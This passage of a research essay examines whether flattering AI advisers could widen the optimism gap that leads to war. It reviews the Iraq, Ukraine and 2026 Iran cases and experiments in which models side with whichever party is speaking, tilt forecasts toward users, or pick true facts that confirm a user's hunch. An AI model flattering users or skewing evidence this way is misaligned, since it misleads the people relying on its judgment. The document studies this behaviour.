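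Better advice might not have kept the peace. *The National Interest* doubts that the war was avoidable even if Saddam had believed the threats. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, also writing on Duck of Minerva, argue that uncertainty and the fear of a future shift in power can explain the invasion without any misperception. A state that can't tell whether its rival is building dangerous weapons may prefer to attack before it finds out. If that was the cause, the war was mainly a commitment problem, which an honest adviser in Baghdad couldn't have solved.

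Lake replies that a rational model can be possible without being true. He stresses that Saddam wanted to convince Washington that he had disarmed, without looking defenceless to Iran or his own people. *What the Enemy Knows* argues that uncertainty about the rival's beliefs was enough for war, because a leader who knows he is weak may still stand firm if he can't be sure that his enemy knows it too.

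It is well established that Saddam's officials flattered him, but not that their flattery affected the outcome. They flattered him because they were afraid and because he had removed the officials who didn't. Training a language model on human approval can also lead it to flatter people, though not out of fear.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In February 2022, Vladimir Putin spoke of his compatriots' "invincible force" and Volodymyr Zelensky called Ukrainians "indomitable". Russia's material capabilities were about five times Ukraine's by a standard index. In *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, Debs (2024) quotes both leaders and uses the invasion to ask how two sides can both see a path to victory when one is obviously stronger.

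The usual explanation is that frightened advisers misled Putin. American officials said in late March 2022 that his advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly the army was doing and how much sanctions were hurting, but those briefings came after he had decided to invade. Journalists have also reported that the FSB, Russia's security service, had reassured the Kremlin that Ukrainians would put up little resistance. Outsiders haven't seen the FSB's reports, so nobody can say how much they contributed to the decision.

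As Debs notes, most Western analysts also expected Russia to win quickly, and they had no reason to please Putin. This suggests that flattery can't explain the whole error. It may have affected Russia's judgment of whether Ukrainians would accept a new government more than its military forecast.

Debs's model shows how both sides could rationally be confident. Two countries bargain over two periods, and a war in the first may or may not settle the dispute. Each knows its own military capabilities and resolve but is uncertain about the other's. In one equilibrium, the strong country makes a harsh offer that only a rival with weak capabilities and little resolve would accept. If the offer is refused, the strong country fights, hoping that the enemy will collapse at the first blow and that it will never have to make concessions. The weak country refuses if it can survive that blow, because it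 hopes the strong country has little resolve and will offer better terms once the quick victory doesn't come. Debs applies the model to the Pacific War of 1941 to 1945 between Japan and the United States.

The two sides in this model are optimistic about different stages of the war, which makes a flattering mediator's job easier than the river valley example suggested. The mediator wouldn't have to deny that one army is five times the size of the other. It could tell the strong government that its enemy will collapse and the weak government that its enemy will tire, and neither prediction would contradict anything the governments could check in advance.

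Russia misjudged the opening campaign more than Ukraine did. Zelensky had played down American warnings of an imminent invasion in January, perhaps to prevent a panic, but once the war began, his confidence that Ukraine would survive the first assault proved better founded than the forecasts of its defeat. This fits Slantchev and Tarar's account, in which a state gambles that its rival is weak, better than Blainey's, in which both governments are equally deluded.

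Research on dictatorships suggests that Iraq and Russia fit a pattern. Jessica Weeks found that personalist dictators, whose officials can't restrain or remove them, start more military conflicts than other autocrats and tend to do worse in their wars. Tyler Jost argues that leaders who fear their own officials often cut themselves off from them, and then miscalculate more often because they lack good information.

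We would expect an overoptimistic leader to start wars and lose them. But Weeks also gives another explanation. A dictator whom nobody can punish for defeat has less to lose from a risky war, so he may knowingly take the risk. Such a leader might receive candid advice and ignore it.

### The war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran during talks about its nuclear programme. The first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader. *Missing Intelligence*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that the Trump administration expected that killing Iran's leaders would probably bring a quick victory. No quick victory followed, the government in Tehran survived, and some analysts think it became more hardline.

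This is the first large war in which people have seriously blamed AI flattery for a leader's overconfidence. The record of how AI was used in the war is fairly detailed, but it mostly covers targeting.

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone footage, radar signals and intercepted messages into one picture of the battlefield. Anthropic's model Claude became part of it in late 2024. Commanders could ask the combined system for lists of targets ranked by importance, and after a strike it could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Angelo (2026), in *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the military used Claude even though Trump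 had told agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic.

On the first day, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare says it is unclear whether AI played a part. Intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base, and officials blamed human error. Even if AI put the school on a target list, the failure would have come from old data and poor checking rather than flattery.

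Choosing targets is also a different task from judging whether a war will succeed, which is what the claim about flattery concerns. Marcus's *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* starts from a diplomat's remark that the United States had underestimated Iran's resilience and overestimated the chance of changing its government. Marcus, a long-standing critic of generative AI, presumes that American officials used AI in their strategy and gives three reasons why it might have served them badly. The third is sycophancy, and he finds it "not altogether difficult to imagine" some senior officials succumbing to it. He presents this as a quick guess and gives no evidence that it happened.

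A passage reposted under the title *Was the Iran War caused by AI psychosis?* claims that AI simulations had projected a rapid collapse of the Iranian government and that AI models had forecast securing the Strait of Hormuz within 12 hours. The repost provides no evidence and doesn't identify the simulations, the models or any official who saw the results. The claims would be important if true, but there is currently no good reason to believe them.

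Accounts of how Trump decided point to the people he heard from. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* reports that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, came to Washington in early February and argued that the United States could quickly shatter Iran's military and perhaps bring down its government. Trump's own officials were unimpressed. CIA director John Ratcliffe reportedly called the plan for regime change "farcical", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly dismissed it with a swear word. General Dan Caine, the country's top military officer, described the risks without recommending for or against the plan, and the vice president expressed doubts about escalation.

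The intelligence agencies had warned about the Strait of Hormuz too. According to RUSI, the CIA had also judged before the war that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guard might replace Khamenei. So the president had candid advice and set it aside. *Just Security* calls this "permission capture", in which a leader hears the warnings but gives more weight to whoever makes action sound easy.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the story, in which AI flattery left the president without anyone to contradict him. It doesn't rule out that a flattering system was one more source of approval. It also shows a limit to honest advice, since a leader who can choose among advisers may keep listening until he finds one he likes.

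According to RUSI, Trump's expectations for Iran were also inflated by the success of a January raid in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, with little bloodshed. That kind of optimism doesn't require flattery, but AI may have contributed to it indirectly. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that the military had used Anthropic's tools to plan the raid, which Anthropic learned only afterwards. An adviser that is good at planning raids could make a leader too confident about wars without flattering anyone. This is also a guess, though the raid and its success are on record.

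Two people asked AI models how a war with Iran might turn out. Alex de Waal, a scholar of war and peacemaking, had Claude write a memo to the president on the possible outcomes of joining an Israeli attack, using only material published by 26 February. He reports in World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* that the memo gave a rapid political collapse in Iran a 10 to 15 percent chance, a long regional war 40 to 50 percent, and a stalemate in which hardliners strengthened their control 35 to 45 percent. The memo also predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting to see how the fighting went. A reader of Marcus's post wrote that just before the war, the Chinese model DeepSeek had put the odds of installing an acceptable government in Tehran at basically zero.

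De Waal's memo was gloomier than the White House and closer to what happened, but it is weak evidence. He asked for scenarios and risks, including how Iran might retaliate, which invites a cautious answer. He checked the dates of the sources, but he couldn't easily check whether anything the model had learned later influenced its estimates. Most importantly, he didn't ask as someone who wanted the war. A system that leans towards whoever is asking might have given a more optimistic answer to an official who had already decided on war.

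The public record shows that AI helped to fight the war, but doesn't establish that it helped to start it. No conversation has been published in which a senior official asked a model whether the attack would succeed, so we can't know whether any answer was flattering or changed anything. This lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because few people seem to have been checking. *Defense One* found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect their users' judgement.

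Mutual optimism is also hard to show here. The attack surprised Iran's leaders in the middle of negotiations, which suggests that they misjudged how close the danger was but does not show that they expected to win. The documented overconfidence was in Washington, where Netanyahu also brought a confident case from Israel. One side's optimism can be enough for war, as in Slantchev and Tarar's model. There was also no mediator flattering both governments.

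### The warning in *PLA Daily*

The worry extends beyond critics of the American government. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports on an article published on 9 June 2026 in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces. The article called the tendency of AI models to cater to their users, even by endorsing obvious errors, a "severe threat", and attributed this tendency to training and human feedback. It warned that such systems could distort assessments and leave out alternatives, reinforcing commanders' prejudices and validating choices they had already made. It argued that both tactical and strategic miscalculations become more likely as armies bring generative AI into intelligence assessment, wargaming and command.

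Liu mentions no case of this happening, so the article is better evidence of what Chinese military writers fear than of what AI has done. Beijing has repeatedly said that AI should not replace humans in battlefield decisions. That rule offers little protection against flattery, because flattery changes what the human believes while leaving the decision to the human.

The article also points to a danger that can arise without a mediator. If Chinese and American commanders each consult their own AI system, and each system favours its user, the optimism gap between the two countries could grow in the same way as the one between the claimants to the river valley.

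## Do AI systems tell each side of a dispute what it wants to hear?

The mediator in the river valley widens the optimism gap because it favours A when A asks and B when B asks. Giving both governments the same wrong figure would not widen the gap. Researchers can test for this fault by presenting the same dispute to a model twice, once from each side. The tests so far mostly use personal quarrels, and in them many models tend to side with whoever is speaking. There is much less evidence on whether models do the same with forecasts, which matter most for bargaining.

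### Praise, agreement and inflated forecasts

Suppose a minister from government A asks the mediator about the valley. The mediator might praise the minister's grasp of strategy, agree that A has the better claim to the land, or put A's chance of winning a war at 62 percent when the true figure is 50. All three are flattery in the everyday sense, but they affect the bargaining differently.

Only the inflated forecast directly changes the bargaining calculation, by raising the least that A will accept by 0.12. Praise and agreement don't change A's estimate of its chances, but they may have other effects. Praise may make the minister readier to trust the next forecast. Agreement may make a settlement harder to reach, since the motorcycle experiments suggest that people who feel entitled to more may turn down settlements that would leave them better off. Most studies of sycophancy measure praise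 or agreement, so they can show that a model favours the user but not that it would misstate the odds of a war.

### One quarrel told from both sides

The main test of whether models side with both parties uses a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 1,591 posts whose writers had been judged not in the wrong, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the point of view of the other person, who was at fault. Eleven models then judged each version separately, answering only whether the narrator was in the wrong. A model that judges the quarrel consistently should clear one narrator and blame the other.

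On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48 percent of the pairs. The rate was 15 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 percent for GPT-5, 40 percent for GPT-4o and 68 percent for Llama-3-8B, a small open model. A Llama model almost nine times as large had nearly the same rate, 67 percent.

A model that decided each case by coin toss would favour no one, yet it would clear both narrators in 25 percent of the pairs. Rates of 15 or 22 percent could therefore come largely from ordinary mistakes, although a consistent judge would score close to zero. Coin-tossing can't explain a rate of 68 percent, which a model can reach only by clearing most of the people who tell it their story.

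Clearing both people is less contradictory than it sounds, though, because sometimes neither has behaved badly, and the models weren't allowed to say so. Two armies can't both win the same war, so a model that tells two roommates that neither did anything wrong might still refuse to tell each of two opposing governments that it will win.

The retold stories are another weakness. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52 percent of them had lost important details. If a retelling leaves out the insult that started the quarrel, a model that clears the second narrator is judging a milder story. Counting only the faithful retellings lowered the rate of clearing both sides by 13 percentage points, but the rate remained substantial. In Wang's tests, DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, cleared both narrators in 49 percent of the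 pairs, compared with 66 percent for DeepSeek V3.

Real people leave out damaging details too. A government describing a border clash in private may not mention that its own soldiers fired first. A model that accepts each government's account as true could favour both even if it has no tendency to flatter. The models in this test were never given the other person's story, so the test is closer to two governments separately consulting the same chatbot than to one mediator who has heard from both.

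### Newer models and the websites people use

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the both-sides test with 1,000 pairs and four newer models, and also checked whether it matters how a person reaches the model. Researchers usually connect through an API, a channel meant for programmers. A review that Klem and Peters cite found that 96 percent of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on APIs. Most other people use the company's website or app, where the company may add its own instructions and other features.

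| Model | Cleared both narrators, through the API | Cleared both narrators, on the website |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The fault had not disappeared by the spring of 2026. Three of the four models cleared both narrators much more often on the website than through the API, so API tests can make a chatbot look more even-handed than the version people use. The fourth, DeepSeek, cleared both far more often through the API. The website results were fairly stable. Klem and Peters submitted each story three times, and in 91 percent of cases the three runs agreed on whether the model had cleared both sides.

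The study doesn't show what causes the differences. Klem and Peters suspect that companies instruct their chatbots to be warm and supportive, and other research suggests that warmth increases sycophancy. The results also apply only to the time of testing, and OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default model while Klem and Peters were still collecting answers. A foreign ministry would probably run a model with its own instructions, so it couldn't learn much about that system from either column and would have to test it directly.

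One-word verdicts may also miss some of the flattery. When Cheng and colleagues let the models write full replies, the models accepted both narrators' framing in 76 percent of the pairs. GPT-5 did so in 81 percent, although its one-word verdicts had cleared both narrators in only 22 percent. An adviser could therefore give a balanced verdict and still reason from each party's own assumptions.

Those higher figures are less reliable, however, because GPT-4o graded the replies. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed well with human graders, but Klem and Peters found weaker agreement using the same grading rules. On the replies where their two human graders agreed, GPT-4o matched them on framing only 64 percent of the time. It flagged 52 percent of those replies, while the humans flagged 30 percent.

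The grading rules can also count kindness as flattery. As *FIGS* (2026) notes, a reply counts as validating if it acknowledges the user's feelings. A mediator could tell a government that its anger is understandable and then explain that it would lose a war. That reply would count as sycophantic, even though it might narrow the optimism gap. The one-word test avoids these problems because it needs no grader.

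### Does the model favour the user or the story?

A model might clear both narrators because it favours the user, or because any story sounds reasonable when only one side tells it. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user seemed to be asking about somebody else, and the verdicts changed very little. GPT-4o's rate fell from 40 to 35 percent, and the larger Llama model's rose from 67 to 68. The one-sided story therefore seems to explain much of the result, at least for these models. But a model may still treat the person in the story as the user. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote other requests for advice this way, some models still answered with "you".

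*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) kept the description of a dispute between Party A and Party B the same and changed only which side the user was on. Both models tested, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, still tended to side with the user. This is closer to the river valley case, because only the person asking has changed.

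A researcher can also measure a model's lean in a single case by asking the same question without revealing the user's side. Nobody can do this with a human adviser, who can't forget who the client is. Christian and Mazor found that telling the models to ignore which side the user was on didn't remove the lean and sometimes made it worse. Showing them the answer of a copy that hadn't been told the user's side reduced the lean dramatically, though the models still sometimes overrode that answer in the user's favour.

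Models don't seem to favor people just because they read a sympathetic description of them. In *Judge AI* (2026), GPT decided whether to uphold a criminal conviction, and it made little difference whether the defendant was sympathetic. Human judges were more likely to uphold the conviction if the defendant was unsympathetic. The model was acting as a neutral judge, and neither party to the case was its user. The same model might assess a border dispute fairly in a report for both governments but favor each government when speaking to it alone. No single study has tested both situations, and the comparison across these experiments is loose.

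### Forecasts that depend on who is asking

The most direct test would be to ask a model for the same probability several times and change only what it is told about the user. *CheatBench* (2026), a collection of tests for AI systems that game their tasks, includes a similar test. A model estimates the chance of each of seven future events, such as a crewed landing on Mars by 2040 or an AI licensed to practise law by 2035. It gets each question three times, once with no information about the user. In the other two versions, the user claims to work in the field and either believes that the event will happen or doubts it. A forecast counts as sycophantic if it moves towards the user's view.

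The test uses these seven questions because models' answers to them had moved in both directions in earlier trials. It therefore shows that forecasts can follow the user, but not how common this is. None of the questions is about a war, a lawsuit or a negotiation.

A model can also shift its forecast against the user. *CheatBench* includes a separate question about an investment, and part of the shift on that question may come from models rating the user's plan less favorably. If a mediator did this to both governments, each would underrate its own chances and the bargaining range would widen.

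Moving towards the user's view can also be good forecasting, since someone who works in a field may have information that the model lacks. *BASIL* (2025) proposes a way to separate this from flattery. The model gives an estimate with no opinion in the prompt, then with a third party's opinion, and then with the same opinion presented as the user's.

Suppose a model estimates a 40 percent chance of an event when given no one's opinion. Its estimate rises to 50 percent when it is told that another person expects the event, and to 60 percent when it is told that the user does. The first increase could be a reasonable response to new evidence. The second is harder to defend, because only the person holding the opinion has changed. *BASIL* measures such changes in log odds. Here the odds go from 2:3 to 1:1 to 3:2, so each step multiplies them by 1.5 and the two increases count equally.

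The same method would work for the river valley dispute. A researcher could give a model one file on the two armies and ask for A's chance of winning, posing first as a neutral analyst, then as an official of A, then as an official of B. If the answers were 0.50, 0.58 and 0.42, the model would be adding 0.08 to each side's estimate of its own chance of winning, and the optimism gap would be 0.16. Nobody appears to have published this test for a war, or for a lawsuit in which a model advises the plaintiff and then the defendant.

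The closest test for lawsuits, *DLawBench*, covers only one side of each dispute. In it, 26 models interviewed a simulated client for up to ten turns and then wrote a legal memo, which graders compared with the court's findings. The test uses 461 Chinese and American cases, and about two-thirds of the facts in a typical case are in dispute. In one case about performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95 percent of the relevant facts. But it built its memo on the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages, without first establishing whether any contract or policy promised the bonus.

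A memo like that would probably make a client too hopeful. But the models didn't estimate the chance of winning, so the test can't measure how much too hopeful. It also can't show whether the same model would have written an equally one-sided memo for the employer. Court opinions usually set out both parties' accounts, so a researcher could simulate the opponent as well and compare the two memos.

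### A mediator that meets one party at a time

The experiments by Bergen and Kraus more closely resemble the private session. In them, a mediator prepared students for a dispute among roommates. The first AI mediator affirmed students about twice as often as the human mediators did. After the session, students who had met with the AI attached slightly more importance to the disputed issues than before, while those who had met with a human attached less.

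A change in how important an issue seems can affect a bargain even when the AI makes no forecast, as when it affirms a student's feelings about chores. If an adviser leads both governments to value the valley 25 percent more, the losses from a war fall from 20 percent of the valley's value to 16 percent. A smaller optimism gap is then enough to prevent a deal. Ratings on a five-point scale can't be converted into numbers like these, so the experiment shows at most the direction of the effect.

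Students' other answers in the first study were mixed. Those who talked with the AI system felt better prepared to stay true to their principles (up from 3.60 to 4.07 out of 5), while those who saw a human mediator showed no clear change. This fits Bergen and Kraus's reading that the AI system made people more entrenched. But both groups also became more confident that the outcome would be good for everyone, which should make a deal easier. Bergen and Kraus didn't ask the students how much they expected to get, so the study didn't directly measure the kind of optimism that leaves no deal both sides would accept.

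The system's design helps explain the affirmation. One part wrote messages, and another checked each message before the student saw it. The checker rejected only 2.6 percent. A single encouraging message usually looks harmless, and the checker didn't track how many the student had already received. The system also had instructions to hold an empathetic conversation and end it with reassurance, so some of the warmth was intended.

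For the second study, Bergen and Kraus changed the instructions and made the checker stricter, so that it objected to 22.2 percent of messages. Affirmation fell below the human mediators' level, but the new students still became more confident about negotiating (from 3.68 to 4.41), so a less flattering mediator doesn't necessarily discourage people. Bergen and Kraus don't report how the importance ratings changed in this study, and it's therefore unclear whether the new instructions also reduced entrenchment.

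The evidence has other limits besides the small samples and the lack of a negotiation afterwards. Bergen and Kraus didn't assign students at random between the two versions of the AI system, and both versions used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The other two roommates were fictional, so the system never prepared two people with opposing interests in the same dispute. Bergen and Kraus plan to test this next.

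Few studies have placed an AI model between two parties. According to *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), earlier research with a model in a supporting role had it help one side, as an adviser, coach or delegate. The paper reports no known published study in which a confidential model between two real parties proposed a binding agreement that both could accept or refuse.

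### When both sides are machines

AI systems can also become too optimistic about their own chances. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round debates on government policy between pairs drawn from ten models. After each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning. Since only one side can win, the average should have been 50 percent.

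The models' average estimate of their own chance of winning was 72.9 percent after the opening speeches, which they wrote without seeing their opponent's case. By the end it had risen to 83.3 percent, even though each model had read two opposing speeches. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both sides finished with an estimate of at least 75 percent. Human college debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, with an average estimate of 65 percent, but their estimates varied much more.

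Some of these models may have been better debaters than others and could reasonably expect to win, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves and told them that their opponents were equally capable. Their average confidence in winning still rose during the debates, from 64.1 to 75.2 percent. When told that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, the models began at an average of 50 percent but ended at 57.1.

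This is mutual optimism between AI models, and it arose without flattery, since each model rated its own side in private and had no user to please. The models resemble the law students who argued one side of a case and then expected that side to win. The order of the speeches may have contributed, because each model gave its estimates after writing its own latest speech but before reading its opponent's, though a careful forecaster would have allowed for the missing reply.

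At 83.3 percent each, the two estimates add up to 1.67, an optimism gap of 0.67. That would rule out a deal even in Fearon's example, where fighting destroys 40 percent of the prize. At 57.1 percent each, the gap is 0.14, and the governments in the river valley could still agree if they stood to lose 20 percent by fighting. These models were debating for points and had no settlement to accept or refuse, so the figures are weak evidence of how AI negotiators would behave. But an AI agent bargaining for a government could overrate its side's chances even if it never flatters anyone. A mediator that helps each party build its best case might also come to overrate that case, in addition to any flattery.

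## Do people believe a flattering adviser or correct for it?

In the algebra for the river valley, both governments believe what the mediator tells them. But people who know that a salesman praises everything learn to ignore the praise, and two governments might treat an AI mediator the same way. The experimental results on this seem to conflict. In some experiments, people became surer of themselves after talking with a flattering chatbot, but in another, which covered 30 kinds of decision, such a chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

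### Surer of being right

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate was zero for some of the questions. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time. The size of the difference between models and people depends on which human baseline is used. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter about the study, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect.

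They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 percent of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others.

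Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they were in the right, not whether they would win. But believing you are right can also make it harder to settle, as in the motorcycle case.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI system. Those told it came from AI trusted it less, but the flattery affected them just as much. The flattery had more effect on participants who considered the adviser objective, and many described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

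People may miss the flattery partly because of how the replies are worded. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed and asked whether this was wrong. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The reply never used the words "you are right" and reads like a neutral assessment.

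Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found something similar in politics. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Short conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. The flattering chatbots also raised people's opinions of their own intelligence and empathy. Participants thought the flattering chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, and people are unlikely to correct for a bias they haven't noticed.

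People's views changed because they were given one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. A mediator that stopped complimenting ministers but still chose facts to suit them might therefore do nearly as much harm.

Cheng and colleagues compared flattering advice with disapproving advice, but had no group that went without advice. Their results could therefore have come about because the disapproving chatbot made people humbler, even if the flattering one had no effect. They also tried neutral replies, but found that people often took them as approval.

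### How flattery misleads a careful reasoner

Flattery can work on people who are neither vain nor gullible. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a reasoner who forms a hunch, tells it to a chatbot and asks for more evidence. A flattering chatbot, unlike an honest one, draws its examples from the world as it would be if the hunch were true, rather than as it is. The reasoner doesn't know this and treats each example as further evidence for the hunch.

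Suppose the two armies in the river valley are evenly matched. Each government starts out undecided but mentions a hunch that its own army is stronger. The mediator passes on reports one at a time, and both governments know that when one army is stronger, 60 percent of reports favour it. With an honest mediator, about half of the reports would favour each side, and both governments would stay undecided. A flattering mediator chooses reports as if the listener's hunch were correct, so about 30 out of 50 favour the listener's army. A government that takes them for a fair sample should become 98 percent sure that its army is stronger. After 50 reports of its own, its rival should be just as sure that its own army is stronger.

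Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief in a large group of such reasoners doesn't move. Each individual becomes surer of a first hunch, but the hunches differ, so the changes cancel out. In the same way, the mediator's two wrong figures averaged out to the true odds.

They tested the idea by asking 557 people to solve a well-known puzzle, working out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that fitted the rule. Someone who guesses "each number is two more than the last" learns little from 8, 10, 12 but a lot from 2, 8, 14.

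Of the people who used the ordinary chatbot, 5.9 percent found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw randomly chosen sequences. Over the three rounds, confidence rose by 5 points out of 100 in the chatbot group and fell by 57 in the random-sequence group. The ordinary chatbot had no instructions to flatter anyone, but it had about the same effect as a version instructed to confirm each guess. However, the puzzle is abstract and little was at stake. This experiment also compared only different kinds of advice, with no group that received none.

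In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used simulations to study whether a warning about flattery would help. A perfectly rational user discusses a yes-or-no question with a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round, the user voices an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a flattering one reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, even if it has to make something up. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each level of flattery and counted how often the user became 99 percent sure of the wrong answer.

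This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened to an unsuspecting user half the time when the chatbot flattered in every reply. Limiting the chatbot to facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention.

A user who knew the chatbot might flatter, and who tried to estimate how much, was misled far less often. But moderate flattery still misled this user more often than an impartial chatbot did. Heavy flattery with invented facts worked less well because the user noticed it and stopped listening. Flattery with selected true facts was harder to detect, and it misled the suspicious user more often than flattery with invented facts. Two governments would presumably insist on a mediator that gets its facts right, so they should worry most about one that flatters them by choosing which true facts to report.

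These simulations show what can happen to a rational person, but they don't measure how often it happens to real people. The simulated user also has no other source of information, while a government has its own intelligence services.

### A flattering chatbot that narrowed disagreement

Unlike the other studies, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran an experiment with a group that received no advice. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30. The tasks included estimating a tax bill, forecasting the stock market, playing a prisoner's dilemma and sharing money with a stranger.

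Participants read about a task and said which way they were leaning. Some then decided straight away, while others first talked with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, for up to four minutes. The suggested opening message told the chatbot which way the participant was leaning, for example that they had $3 and were inclined to send a substantial amount to a stranger. In a third condition, the chatbot had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann then measured how far apart the final choices were between people who had leaned in opposite directions.

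The ordinary chatbot was clearly flattering. About 62 percent of its arguments supported the user's leaning. In all 30 tasks it agreed more than it disagreed and praised more than it criticised.

Even so, it brought the two groups' choices closer by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely choices in a task vary). Without a chatbot, the groups were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the conversations closed roughly a fifth of the gap. Both groups moved towards each other by about the same amount.

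The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the effect was statistically clear in only ten, even by a lenient standard. In one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, the groups moved apart. The effect did not clearly depend on whether a task was moral, strategic or complex, or whether it had a correct answer. In tasks with a correct answer, people who had used the chatbot came closer to it.

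The size of the effect depends partly on three tasks in which people chose between only two options. Someone who has chosen "yes" can only move toward "no", so even random changes of mind look like convergence. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty instead of their choices in those tasks, the overall effect fell to 0.13 standard deviations but still showed convergence.

Participants also guessed what other people had chosen, and those guesses converged by 0.11 standard deviations. Such guesses are loosely related to the mediator's message that "they will yield", since both concern what other people do. But the chatbot also made people more confident that their final decision was the best one for them. Two negotiators who are closer together but more confident in their own decisions could still find it hard to compromise.

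In the more flattering version, 77 percent of the arguments supported the user, and the convergence almost disappeared. The extra flattery left people further apart than the ordinary chatbot did, as the work of Cheng, Rathje and their colleagues would suggest, but the difference from having no chatbot was 0.03 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

Most experts had expected a different result. Of the 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, most correctly predicted that the chatbot would flatter, but 82.3 percent thought that such a chatbot would drive people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that asking about flattery first may have encouraged pessimistic answers.

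They also checked whether their chatbots were unusually mild by sending the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About three-quarters flattered less than the ordinary version in the experiment, and none flattered as much as the heavier version. Flattery had shown no upward trend since 2024.

Participants found the more flattering version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again, but the alternative was a chatbot that disapproved of them. The two results are therefore compatible. People may like a chatbot that takes their side without wanting one that flatters them too much.

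### Subtracting the expected tilt

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence with a short model. The adviser has some real information and shifts it towards what the user already thinks. A user who expects the shift subtracts it and keeps the information. Two users who disagree then both move towards the same underlying estimate, as they would if the adviser didn't flatter them.

The model fits the river valley with a change of labels. Before any advice, the two governments' estimates of A's chances differ by D, which is the optimism gap. The mediator's honest estimate of A's chances is m. It tells A that the figure is m + b and tells B that it is m − b, where b is the tilt. Each government expects a tilt of b' and corrects for it, so A works with m + b − b' and B with m − b + b'. Each then gives the corrected figure a weight of w and its own earlier estimate a weight of 1 − w. Subtracting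 B's new estimate from A's leaves:

new gap = (1 − w)D + 2w(b − b')

This is only an illustration, since nobody has estimated these quantities for a government. The first term is the part of the original disagreement that remains after both sides have listened to the same mediator. The second is the flattery that the two sides did not expect, counted once for each private session. The honest estimate m cancels out, as the true odds did in the earlier algebra. That algebra was the special case in which the governments agreed at the start (D = 0), adopted the mediator's figure (w = 1) and expected no flattery (b' = 0).

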